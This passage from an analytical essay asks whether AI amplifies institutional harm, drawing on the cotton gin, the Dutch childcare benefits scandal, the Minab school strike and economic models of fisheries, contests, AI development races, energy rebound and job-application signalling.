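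Pessimists might cite the cotton gin as a technology that strengthened a cruel institution. The cotton that grew best inland in the American South had seeds that clung to the fibre, and by the usual account a worker needed about a day to clean a pound by hand. With the machine Eli Whitney built in 1793, one person could clean many times as much. Planters used it to grow far more cotton and forced more people to grow it, although the machine could have spared enslaved people some tedious work.

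| Year | Cotton crop (bales) | Enslaved people in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,000 | 698,000 |
| 1800 | 73,000 | 894,000 |
| 1820 | 334,000 | 1.54 million |
| 1840 | 1.35 million | 2.49 million |
| 1860 | 3.84 million | 3.95 million |

These census and crop figures fit the amplification thesis well, but they do not show that the gin caused all of the growth, and it probably did not in the case of the population. The number of enslaved people was already rising by about 2.5% a year in the 1790s. It kept rising at nearly that pace after Congress banned their import from 1808, mainly because of births. Prices are better evidence of cotton's effect on slavery. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) reports that the real price of an enslaved man of prime working age rose by 1.9% a year from 1804, nearly tripling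 by 1860, even as the price of cotton fell. Slaveholders who could earn more from each person had more to lose from abolition. Slaveholders also moved or sold about a million people from the older states to the new cotton lands, which split up many families.

The gin was also only one of several innovations. Olmstead and Rhode studied the records of 6,200 enslaved workers on 142 plantations and found that the amount of cotton a person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. Cotton was still picked by hand, and they attribute most of the rise to new varieties of the plant. Walter Burling brought seed from Mexico City to Natchez, Mississippi, in 1806, and breeders crossed Mexican cotton with local types to produce plants with large, wide-open bolls that were easier to pick. One Mississippi planter thought the new seed mattered as much as the gin. The historian Edward Baptist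 argues instead, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), that overseers raised the pace through systematic torture. Olmstead and Rhode do not doubt the violence, but they think better plants explain the increase more fully.

Cotton output grew by 6.6% a year between 1800 and 1860. In the counties that grew cotton commercially, output per enslaved farm worker rose by 2.4% a year, which implies that the number of workers grew by about 4.2% a year. Over sixty years, output per worker rose about fourfold and the workforce about twelvefold, so most of the growth came from making more people work in the cotton fields. Planters had the legal power to force people to work, and better technology gave them a reason to do so on a larger scale.

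Using the cotton gin did not require slavery. By 1880 the South was growing much more cotton than in 1860, with the same kind of machine and no legal slavery, although many freed people worked as sharecroppers under debt and threats. The gin had enriched whoever controlled the labour, and it took the Civil War to change who had that control.

The gin is a seriously limited guide to AI because it was not a general-purpose technology. It performed one operation on one crop, so almost all its direct benefit went to the people who owned or traded that crop, and it gave abolitionists no comparable help. AI is available to both tax inspectors and tax evaders, and to both the police and the lawyers who challenge them. The gin's history shows that a useful invention can entrench a terrible institution for decades, but not what happens when the invention also strengthens that institution's opponents.

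### The claim that AI damages institutions by design

The amplification thesis implies that a healthy institution has little to fear from AI, but Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, disagree. Their paper, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as universities, the press and the rule of law. They argue that AI weakens these institutions in three ways, even when people use it exactly as its makers intended, and they deny that it is a neutral tool that bad leaders misuse.

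AI erodes expertise because people hand over tasks that used to keep them skilled. A hospital or a newspaper passes on much of its knowledge when junior employees learn from senior ones, and that stops if software does the junior employees' work. Hartzog and Silbey argue that the institution loses whether the system is right or wrong, because correct output leaves employees less skilled and less valued by their employers, while mistakes have to be found and repaired. They cite a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI.

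AI also lets organisations make decisions without the usual scrutiny. When an insurer uses a filter to choose which medical bills to pay, someone has decided what counts as a good reason for refusal, but the patient sees only the bill. Staff who apply a rule by hand can notice that it is unfair and argue about it, whereas software keeps applying the rule without that argument. Hartzog and Silbey's example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to pass on a computer's false warning of American missiles.

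The two professors' third charge is that AI isolates people. Colleagues who consult a chatbot have less reason to consult one another and get less practice at handling disagreement. In a survey they cite, about half of the people who had received "workslop", meaning AI output that created work for its recipient, considered the colleague who sent it less capable, and 42% considered that colleague less trustworthy.

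The account of hidden rules is convincing, and it applies to many systems that governments already use. The evidence on skills and isolation is mostly self-reported, so it cannot show that an institution has become worse at its job. The claim that AI does damage whether it is right or wrong also leaves out how much damage it does. A hospital might accept some loss of skill in reading scans if the software found many more tumours. One supporting argument, Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI systems can recombine ideas but rarely produce truly original ones, is out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

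In the Turkish school trial, pupils with the ordinary chatbot learned less, as Hartzog and Silbey would expect. The chatbot's design caused this, since these pupils had the same aims as the other groups. But a second design based on the same model avoided the harm. A tool's design can therefore cause harm that its users never intended, but that harm is not inherent in AI.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that the argument lacks a baseline. In his abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks what AI's supposed destruction of institutions is being "compared to". Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare universities, courts and newspapers that use AI with ideal versions in which experts deliberate openly and everyone shares a purpose. Real institutions often fall short of this. Many people who go to court, for example, cannot afford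 a lawyer, and their alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help. But easier filing may also overload the courts.

Perlman's question applies to the whole pessimistic case, which needs a comparison between a world with AI and a world without it. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", and they say that removing AI would not necessarily repair them. But if an institution is already failing the people who depend on it, showing that AI would spoil its ideal form does not show that AI would make the actual institution worse. Perlman has an interest of his own, as the head of a law school that has embraced AI enthusiastically. He also disclosed that Anthropic's Claude helped him draft his reply, but neither fact affects whether his question is a good one.

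The legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers in April 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors discuss recent work. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey are right to treat institutions as social processes rather than machines for producing degrees or verdicts. He also finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey may regard the danger as too grave and irreversible for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. His main doubt is about timing. He says the disregard for roles and rules that they attribute to AI was already common, so AI may be less a match than "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". In 2020, for example, reporters at *The New York Times* demanded a say over its separate opinion section, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz thinks the opinion editor should have told them to mind their own business, and the publisher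 should have backed him.

His image is close to premise 2, but it leads to a different prediction from the one in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. If AI is an accelerant, a sound institution could adopt it safely, and the pessimist should worry most about institutions where something has already gone wrong. If AI does damage by design, sound institutions are also in danger. Two recent disasters help show how much each account explains.

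### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps working parents pay for childcare. The tax authority pays in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the account afterwards. In 2013 newspapers reported that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits they were not entitled to. Politicians demanded a crackdown, and the tax authority began using a risk model to select claims for inspection.

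Amnesty International described the model in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model had learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new claim a score between 0 and 1. An official then examined the highest-scoring claims but received no explanation of the scores. For some years, the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

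A model of this kind can make officials' existing suspicions look like facts. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 claims, and 5% of each group's claims contain errors. Officials distrust the first group, so they check 400 of its claims and find 20 errors. They check only 100 of the second group's claims and find 5. If a model counts every unchecked claim as correct, the first group will seem four times as risky, and officials who follow the model's scores will keep checking that group more often.

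But a high score only led to an inspection, and it was the decisions afterwards that ruined families. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance for the year. A family that had received €12,000 and fallen €300 short on its own contribution might have to repay all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also refused normal repayment plans to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence, a decision they often based on very thin evidence.

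Some of the worst treatment did not depend on the model. A special team investigated whole childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects. In 2014, after people had chosen one agency in Eindhoven as a target, the team stopped the allowances of several hundred families who used it, many of whom had a migrant background. By the government's later count, the scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their homes or jobs, and debts broke up families.

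Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents at the Eindhoven agency, pieced together what had happened from individual cases. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority, and Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo. Two journalists, Jan Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as officials. The government resigned the following month.

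In a footnote, Hartzog and Silbey describe the case as one in which AI falsely accused about 30,000 parents of fraud. This gives the model too much of the blame. Officials used it to help choose whom to inspect, but the law and the officials determined what happened to those people. Under a milder law, a parent with a high score might have had to send in some receipts and repay €300. Investigators applying the same law would still have ruined the families in Eindhoven without the model. It is unclear how many victims the model selected.

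Hartzog and Silbey are nevertheless right about one important part of the case. An official who sees a score without reasons cannot tell whether it reflects a missing receipt or a foreign passport, and parents could not contest reasons that nobody gave them. The model therefore helped officials carry out an unjust policy and made the injustice harder to notice. Other Dutch institutions eventually corrected it, but more than six years passed between the Eindhoven case and the government's resignation.

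### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what is known about it comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account.

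The mistake began long before anyone used AI. American databases listed the compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. As Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the military's record of the site was out of date. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

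Staff then fed the site, along with many others, into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the American company Palantir that uses AI to combine intelligence and help commanders choose targets. Maven listed the compound as a recommended target for the first day. The system cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some users had expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is not clear why.

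A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. Former officials interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also thought such systems had largely worked as programmed. This defence is compatible with the amplification thesis and offers little reassurance about it, because a system can work exactly as its buyers intended and still help them make a mistake faster.

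The buyers wanted speed, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said that this pace left less time for further checks. Over recent years the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff reviewed the Minab site before the launch. If comparing a target with recent satellite images took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours. Ten people could do that in 25 hours each, but one person working eight hours a day would need about a month.

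Agre's qualification fits this case better than the simple idea that AI magnifies whatever an army does. Maven sped up the selection of targets, while the capacity to check them shrank for reasons unrelated to AI. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible and have mistaken the pace of strikes for progress towards victory.

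A single strike cannot show whether AI makes bombing more or less dangerous for civilians overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so comparing earlier and later years cannot isolate the effect of AI.

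According to Torpey, Palantir added functions after the strike on Minab that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies. Similar software could have compared the compound with public maps before the war, but the Pentagon had put speed first.

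## When better tools leave everyone worse off

The Dutch tax authority and the Pentagon made mistakes that better-run organisations might have avoided. Premise 3 describes harm that can arise even when every organisation is competent and makes the best choice for itself. Economists have simple models of three situations in which better tools may not help such organisations as a group, or may hurt them: a fishery that anyone may enter, a contest for a fixed prize, and a resource that people use more of when it becomes cheaper to use. Each result holds only under certain conditions, which indicate where AI is likely to do this kind of harm.

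### A fishery that anyone may enter

Open access means that anyone may use a shared resource and nobody can limit the total use. In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon explained why fishers under open access end up making no profit. The biologist Milner Schaefer described mathematically how a fished stock grows, and economists have combined the two accounts ever since.

In the model, a stock of S fish grows each year by

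growth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

where K is the largest stock the sea can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Suppose that K is 100 and r is 0.4. Growth is fastest at a stock of 50, which adds 10 a year. A smaller stock has fewer parents, and a larger one runs short of food.

One unit of fishing effort, say a year's work by 1,000 boats, brings in q × S fish, where q is the boats' catching power. It costs c = 60, and each fish sells for p = 1. If q is 1 and the stock is 100, a unit of effort earns 100 and costs 60. The profit attracts more boats, which reduce the stock until a unit of effort earns only what it costs. That happens when

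S = c/(pq)

which is 60 in this case. The fleet then catches 9.6 a year, exactly as much as the stock grows.

Now suppose that better sonar and nets double q. At a stock of 60, a unit of effort earns 120, so boats pour in and fish the stock down to 30. Fish grow more slowly at that level, and the lasting catch drops to 8.4. A manager who controlled the whole fishery would use the same gear very differently:

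| Catching power | Open access: stock | Open access: catch | Open access: profit | One manager: stock | One manager: catch | One manager: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 9.6 | 0 | 80 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 8.4 | 0 | 65 | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.1 | 0 | 57.5 | 9.8 | 7.2 |

The manager's profit is r(K − a)²/4K, where a is the open-access stock, c/(pq). Better gear lowers a and so raises the profit. Open access differs because, as *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* points out, a fisher keeps the revenue from an extra catch but shares the cost of the depleted stock with everyone else, whereas the manager bears all of it. A government can get the manager's result by limiting the total catch or by taxing it. With q at 2, a tax of about 54% on each fish would hold the stock at 65 and raise 4.9, the same amount the manager would have earned.

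Better gear can increase the catch, even under open access. If q rises from 0.75 to 1, the stock falls from 80 to 60, but the catch rises from 6.4 to 9.6. Anyone who watched only those years would reasonably conclude that the new gear was good for everybody.

The model also shows a missed gain rather than a loss. Under open access, the catch always sells for what the boats cost. As q rises from 1 to 4, the fleet shrinks from 160 boats to 85, and the crews who leave can do other work. Society misses a profit of 7.2, but by this accounting it is no poorer than before. It would be poorer if people had no good substitute for the fish, or if one bad year could wipe out a depleted stock. The model leaves out both dangers because it has a fixed price and smooth growth.

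The cod fishery off Newfoundland had both problems. For about a century before the 1950s, boats there rarely caught more than 300,000 tonnes of northern cod a year. Then factory trawlers arrived from Europe, and the catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1978 it was below 150,000. This part of the history fits the model well, but the stock later collapsed even though Canada had extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles in 1977, excluded most foreign ships and set limits on the catch. The government closed the fishery in 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work, and did not end the closure until 2024.

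Canada's limits were too high, partly because scientists had overestimated the stock. They relied partly on trawler catches, and trawlers with good equipment could still find the remaining dense shoals. Better tools can therefore mislead a manager even when a limit exists. Suppose catching power rises by 3% a year while the stock falls by 3% a year. After twenty years the stock is down by 46%, but the catch per boat has fallen by only 2%. Researchers now try to allow for this. For Korean chub mackerel, *Enhancing data-limited assessments with random effects* (2023) compares an assumption of constant catching power with one in which it rises steadily as vessels and gear improve.

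Subsidies lower the open-access stock just as better gear does, since halving c has the same effect as doubling q. According to *Viability Analysis*, much of the fishing industry survives only because of large public subsidies. Governments therefore sometimes pay for both the fishing that depletes stocks and the officials who try to limit it.

Limiting the total catch can protect fish and still leave crews spending money to outrace each other. This happened in Alaska, where officials capped the halibut catch but let any licensed boat compete for it. By the early 1990s crews were racing to take most of the year's fish in a few openings of about a day each, sometimes in dangerous weather. They had to keep spending money on speed until 1995, when the authorities gave individual owners a share of the catch and the season lengthened to about eight months.

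### A contest for a fixed prize

The halibut crews were in a contest, a rivalry in which each competitor's effort raises its own chance of winning a fixed prize and lowers the others'. The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of contests in 1980. In its simplest form, a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and a unit of effort costs 1. If each buys 25 units, each has an even chance of winning and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. Against a rival who spends 25, spending 16 or 36 gives an expected gain of about 23. Together they spend half the value of the prize competing for it.

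Now suppose a new tool cuts the price of effort to a tenth. If both rivals still bought 25 units, each would pay only 2.5 and expect to gain 47.5. But if one of them bought 133 units for 13.3 while the other stayed at 25, it would win 84% of the time and expect to gain about 71. The other has the same incentive, so both keep adding effort until each buys 250 units. Each then pays 25, as before, and still has an even chance of winning. In this model, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize whatever a unit of effort costs. With ten rivals, total spending rises from half the prize to 90% of it.

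The result depends on effort having no value except in winning. If each unit of effort also produced a public benefit of 0.1, as research sometimes does, the better tool would raise the total benefit from 5 to 50. Total harm would rise by the same amount if each unit instead harmed bystanders by 0.1. Court filings can do this kind of harm if each side writes more only because the other does, since judges have to read it all.

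A cap on effort would preserve the saving. If the rules allowed 25 units each, each rival would spend 2.5 and keep the rest. The prize might also grow when people work harder for it. For example, two firms that use AI to design cheaper batteries compete for customers, but they also enlarge the market, and buyers get better batteries whichever firm wins.

Premise 3 also refers to unequal control. If only one rival gets the cheap tool, it wins 91% of the time. The weaker side sees little point in competing, so each side spends only about 8, and total spending falls from 50 to less than 17. This greatly reduces waste, but the weaker side's expected gain drops from 25 to less than 1. Unequal access to AI can therefore let one side win while spending far less than it would in a stalemate between equally equipped rivals.

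### Developers who trade safety for speed

In some races, competitors risk other people's safety as well as their own money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race of this kind.

In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams do not mind who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

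The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team also wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by d. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Neither wants that risk, but a team that took more care alone would lose the race too often.

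The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column because teams that lose the race still share more of the benefit. If developers shared the gains, or merged, they would have less reason to cut corners. More teams usually increase the risk, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than risk-taking. A larger field is then more likely to contain a very able team that can be careful and still win.

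Teams may take more risks when they know how they compare with their rivals. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Some people want AI companies to publish more about their progress, but publishing what a system can do may encourage rivals to hurry even as it helps regulators.

Better tools could raise or lower the risk. µ measures how much teams differ in ability compared with the head start they could gain by dropping all precautions. If AI helped weak teams catch up, µ would fall and the race would become more dangerous. If AI made safety testing faster, skipping the tests would save less time, so µ would rise and the risk would fall. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change µ, though they suggest favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

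The percentages depend on invented inputs, so they are not a forecast. The model also covers a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can lose customers if one fails badly. Repeated sales therefore give companies a reason to be careful, which the model leaves out. But this protects people only from faults that customers notice and dislike. Customers may not care about harm to strangers, and nobody can switch suppliers after a catastrophe. An agreement to slow the race would have to change what a team gains by breaking it, or let the other teams see when one has broken it.

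### When efficiency increases total use

The rebound effect is the rise in use of a resource that follows when people use it more efficiently. Sometimes the rise is larger than the saving, so total use grows. This is the Jevons paradox, which Hagens expects AI to cause in energy and mining.

Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 1.5%. Suppose that new software halves the electricity each AI task needs and that the price of a task halves too. People then buy 2.83 times as many tasks (2 to the power of 1.5). Each uses half as much electricity as before, so total use rises by 41%. Other elasticities give very different results:

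| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 1.4-fold | Falls by 29% |
| 1.0 | Doubles | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | Rises 2.3-fold | Rises by 15% |
| 1.5 | Rises 2.8-fold | Rises by 41% |

The calculation assumes that the price of a task falls in proportion to the electricity it uses. If electricity made up only a tenth of the price, halving the electricity used per task would cut the price by 5%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, people would then buy just 8% more tasks, and total electricity use would fall by 46%. The assumption of a proportional price fall is often reasonable for AI, because software that needs less computing saves chip time as well as electricity.

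Estimates of the elasticity for computing vary. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites estimates of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013 and about 0.5 for a different cloud market, but neither concerns AI. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. Their preliminary estimate is just above 1, which they think leaves "limited scope" for the Jevons paradox. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) also predicts an elasticity above 1 for AI, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile, but does not measure it.

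The estimate by Demirer and colleagues is the best of these for AI, but it covers only the short run, and a firm may take a year or more to redesign its work around AI after prices fall. In a 2026 article from the same project, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. With a fall that large, small differences in elasticity lead to large differences in total resource use. If the resources used per unit of AI fell in step with price, an elasticity of 1.1 would double total resource use, and an elasticity of 1.5 would multiply it by more than 30.

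Growing use is not harmful in itself, because people buy more of something when it is worth more to them than it costs. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, suppose users first spend 100 on electricity for their tasks. After the price of a task halves, they are better off by about 83, while electricity use rises by 41 units. Society loses overall only if each extra unit of electricity does damage worth more than twice its price. At an elasticity of 1.2, the damage would have to exceed five times the price.

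A gas-fired power station emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190, or about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour of gas power, which is roughly what industrial customers in the United States pay for electricity. That damage is serious, but it would have to be about twice as large to make the rebound a net loss at an elasticity of 1.5. Coal power emits more than twice as much carbon dioxide and could reach that threshold. The threshold for AI is higher still, because users pay for chips and buildings as well as power.

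### What AI does to energy use and emissions

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Data centres' consumption grew by 17% that year, and consumption by centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity.

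This growth happened even though, according to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If every internet search were a simple AI text query, they would together use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. An elasticity of about 1.2 would by itself turn a tenfold gain in efficiency into a 50% rise in electricity use. But this does not prove that efficiency caused the rise. AI also became more capable and better known, and the main providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, so some of the growth would have happened anyway.

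People are also giving AI work that takes more energy. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, estimates that a simple text reply takes a few tenths of a watt-hour at most, while a task for an AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps, can take tens of watt-hours. Kauf also calculates that today's data centres could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Reading time therefore limits demand for chatbots. Agents weaken that limit because they can work overnight on material that nobody will read.

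Earlier alarms about computing and energy proved wrong. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, say that forecasts made during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s failed because they used poor data and missed improvements in efficiency. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports a later period in which data centres' workload rose by 340% and their energy use by only 20–70%, so energy per unit of work must have fallen by roughly two thirds. Luccioni and colleagues argue that AI may not repeat this history, and the 17% growth in 2025 supports them.

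The companies' own emissions have risen too. According to *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), Google's were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and Microsoft reported a 29% increase since 2020. Google's increase came despite better efficiency and more renewable power. The IEA expects emissions from all data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity supply.

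This adds to the problem, but is a small part of it. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), Carbon Brief's summary of the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*, reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, in the middle of the AI boom. The world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Cooling buildings and equipment accounts for about 40% of the expected growth in useful energy over the next decade, so air conditioning contributes much more to that growth than chatbots do.

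AI can also save energy elsewhere, for instance by adjusting industrial processes or running power grids closer to their capacity. The IEA thinks known uses could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy that final users consume, if companies overcome obstacles such as missing data and a shortage of skilled staff. By comparison, 950 TWh is about 3.4 exajoules, or less than 1%. However, AI may make the economy grow faster, which the IEA estimates would raise energy demand by 1–4%. Adding these figures gives anything from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 2%. The sum is crude, because it mixes dates and treats the possible savings as certain, but it suggests that nobody yet knows whether AI will raise or lower total energy use.

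Hagens's example of a deposit that becomes worth mining has a real counterpart in the oil industry. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft's AI was to help Exxon Mobil produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day in Texas and New Mexico. Burning that much oil would release nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, though the net increase would be smaller if other producers pumped less in response. Microsoft's emissions accounts leave out this carbon dioxide, and the emissions savings that AI companies advertise are incomplete without it.

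### Which conditions cause the loss

The atmosphere is an open-access resource wherever no law limits emissions, and a limit changes AI's effect on it just as it does in a fishery. The European Union caps the total emissions of its power stations and makes them buy permits. If a new data centre in Germany needs more coal or gas power, the price of permits rises and somebody else has to emit less. As long as the cap holds, AI can raise the price of electricity but adds little to total emissions. The same data centre would increase the total in a place without a cap.

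A missing limit or a fixed prize explains why people fail to benefit from better tools, but neither is enough to make them worse off than before. In the simplest fishery the gain disappears, and in the simplest contest both sides spend what they spent before. For welfare to fall, the additional activity must also cause damage that the people responsible do not pay for, such as damage to the climate, the safety of strangers or a stock that others rely on. Premise 3 therefore depends mainly on unpriced harm, which the other two conditions make more dangerous by removing the benefits that might have offset it.

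Many uses of AI meet none of these conditions. A small firm that translates its manuals with AI saves money, depletes almost nothing and takes no prize from anyone. The pessimist would have to show that enough uses of AI are harmful to outweigh ordinary savings like these. The models cannot be used to settle this, because it depends on how people use AI and on what the law makes them pay for.

In the invented city where developers use cheap automated designs, damp and cracks are an unpriced harm because they appear only after the developer has sold the building. If the law made developers pay for such repairs for twenty years, a leaky design would cost them more than a sound one, and competition would push them to use AI to find the leaks before they built.

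## How cheap text overloads courts, hiring and science

A person who sends a document to an employer, a court or a journal takes up a reader's time and usually pays little for it. The effort of writing used to limit this burden, because few people would spend weeks on a legal complaint or a research paper that had little chance of success. AI removes most of that effort, but somebody still has to read the result.

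The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* faced the problem early, and stopped taking stories in February 2023 after receiving about five times its usual number. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes the same problem at newspapers, legislatures, courts and academic journals. The organisations that receive this text can adopt AI too, but they usually do so later. An applicant can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while an organisation that lets software choose among applicants has to worry about errors, lawsuits and people who learn to fool it.

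### What a costly letter reveals

Readers could also learn something about senders from the effort they put in. A costly signal is an act that reveals quality because it is harder for less able or less serious people to perform. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973 using education as his example, and it also applies to job applications.

Suppose able workers are worth 100 to an employer and other workers 40, and the two groups are equal in size. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes time and effort equivalent to 10 in pay for an able worker and 70 for anyone else. Employers pay 100 to people who send such a letter and 40 to people who do not. Sending a letter therefore raises a worker's pay by 60, so only able workers gain by writing one. Employers then judge everyone correctly, even though the letter itself produces nothing.

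When AI cuts the cost of a tailored letter to 1 for both groups, everyone writes one. Employers can no longer use the letters to tell the groups apart, so they pay everyone the average of 70.

| | Pay minus letter cost, before AI | Pay minus letter cost, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able worker | 90 | 69 |
| Other worker | 40 | 69 |
| Average | 65 | 69 |

Able workers lose, less able workers gain, and the average worker comes out slightly ahead because nobody spends much on letters any more. Society loses only if it matters who does which job. Suppose every worker is worth 40 in simple work, but in a difficult job the able are worth 100 and the less able only 10. An employer with one worker of each kind gets 140 by giving the difficult job to the able one and simple work to the other. If the employer can't tell them apart, both get the difficult job, because their average value there is 55 rather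 than 40, and the total falls to 110. That loss of 30 is much larger than the 8 the two workers save on letters.

### Hiring on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, workers around the world bid for short jobs, such as building a web page, by submitting a price and a short letter. Anaïs Galdin said in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within minutes. Any further clue about a worker is therefore valuable.

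*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that letters on the site used to work much as Spence described. Before AI, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another helped a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailored letters took time to write and predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully, so employers had good reason to value them. Once language models became common, tailored letters no longer predicted success, and employers became much less willing to pay more for workers who sent them.

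To see who gains and who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before AI and simulated it without letters. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because the ablest workers tend to charge more and now had to compete on price. Workers as a group lost about 4% of what they gained from the market, even counting the effort they saved by not writing letters. Employers did slightly better, since lower wages made up for weaker hires. The total loss was only 1%, so the simulated market was almost as productive but much less fair to good workers. The simulation leaves out anything else AI might do, such as helping people finish the work.

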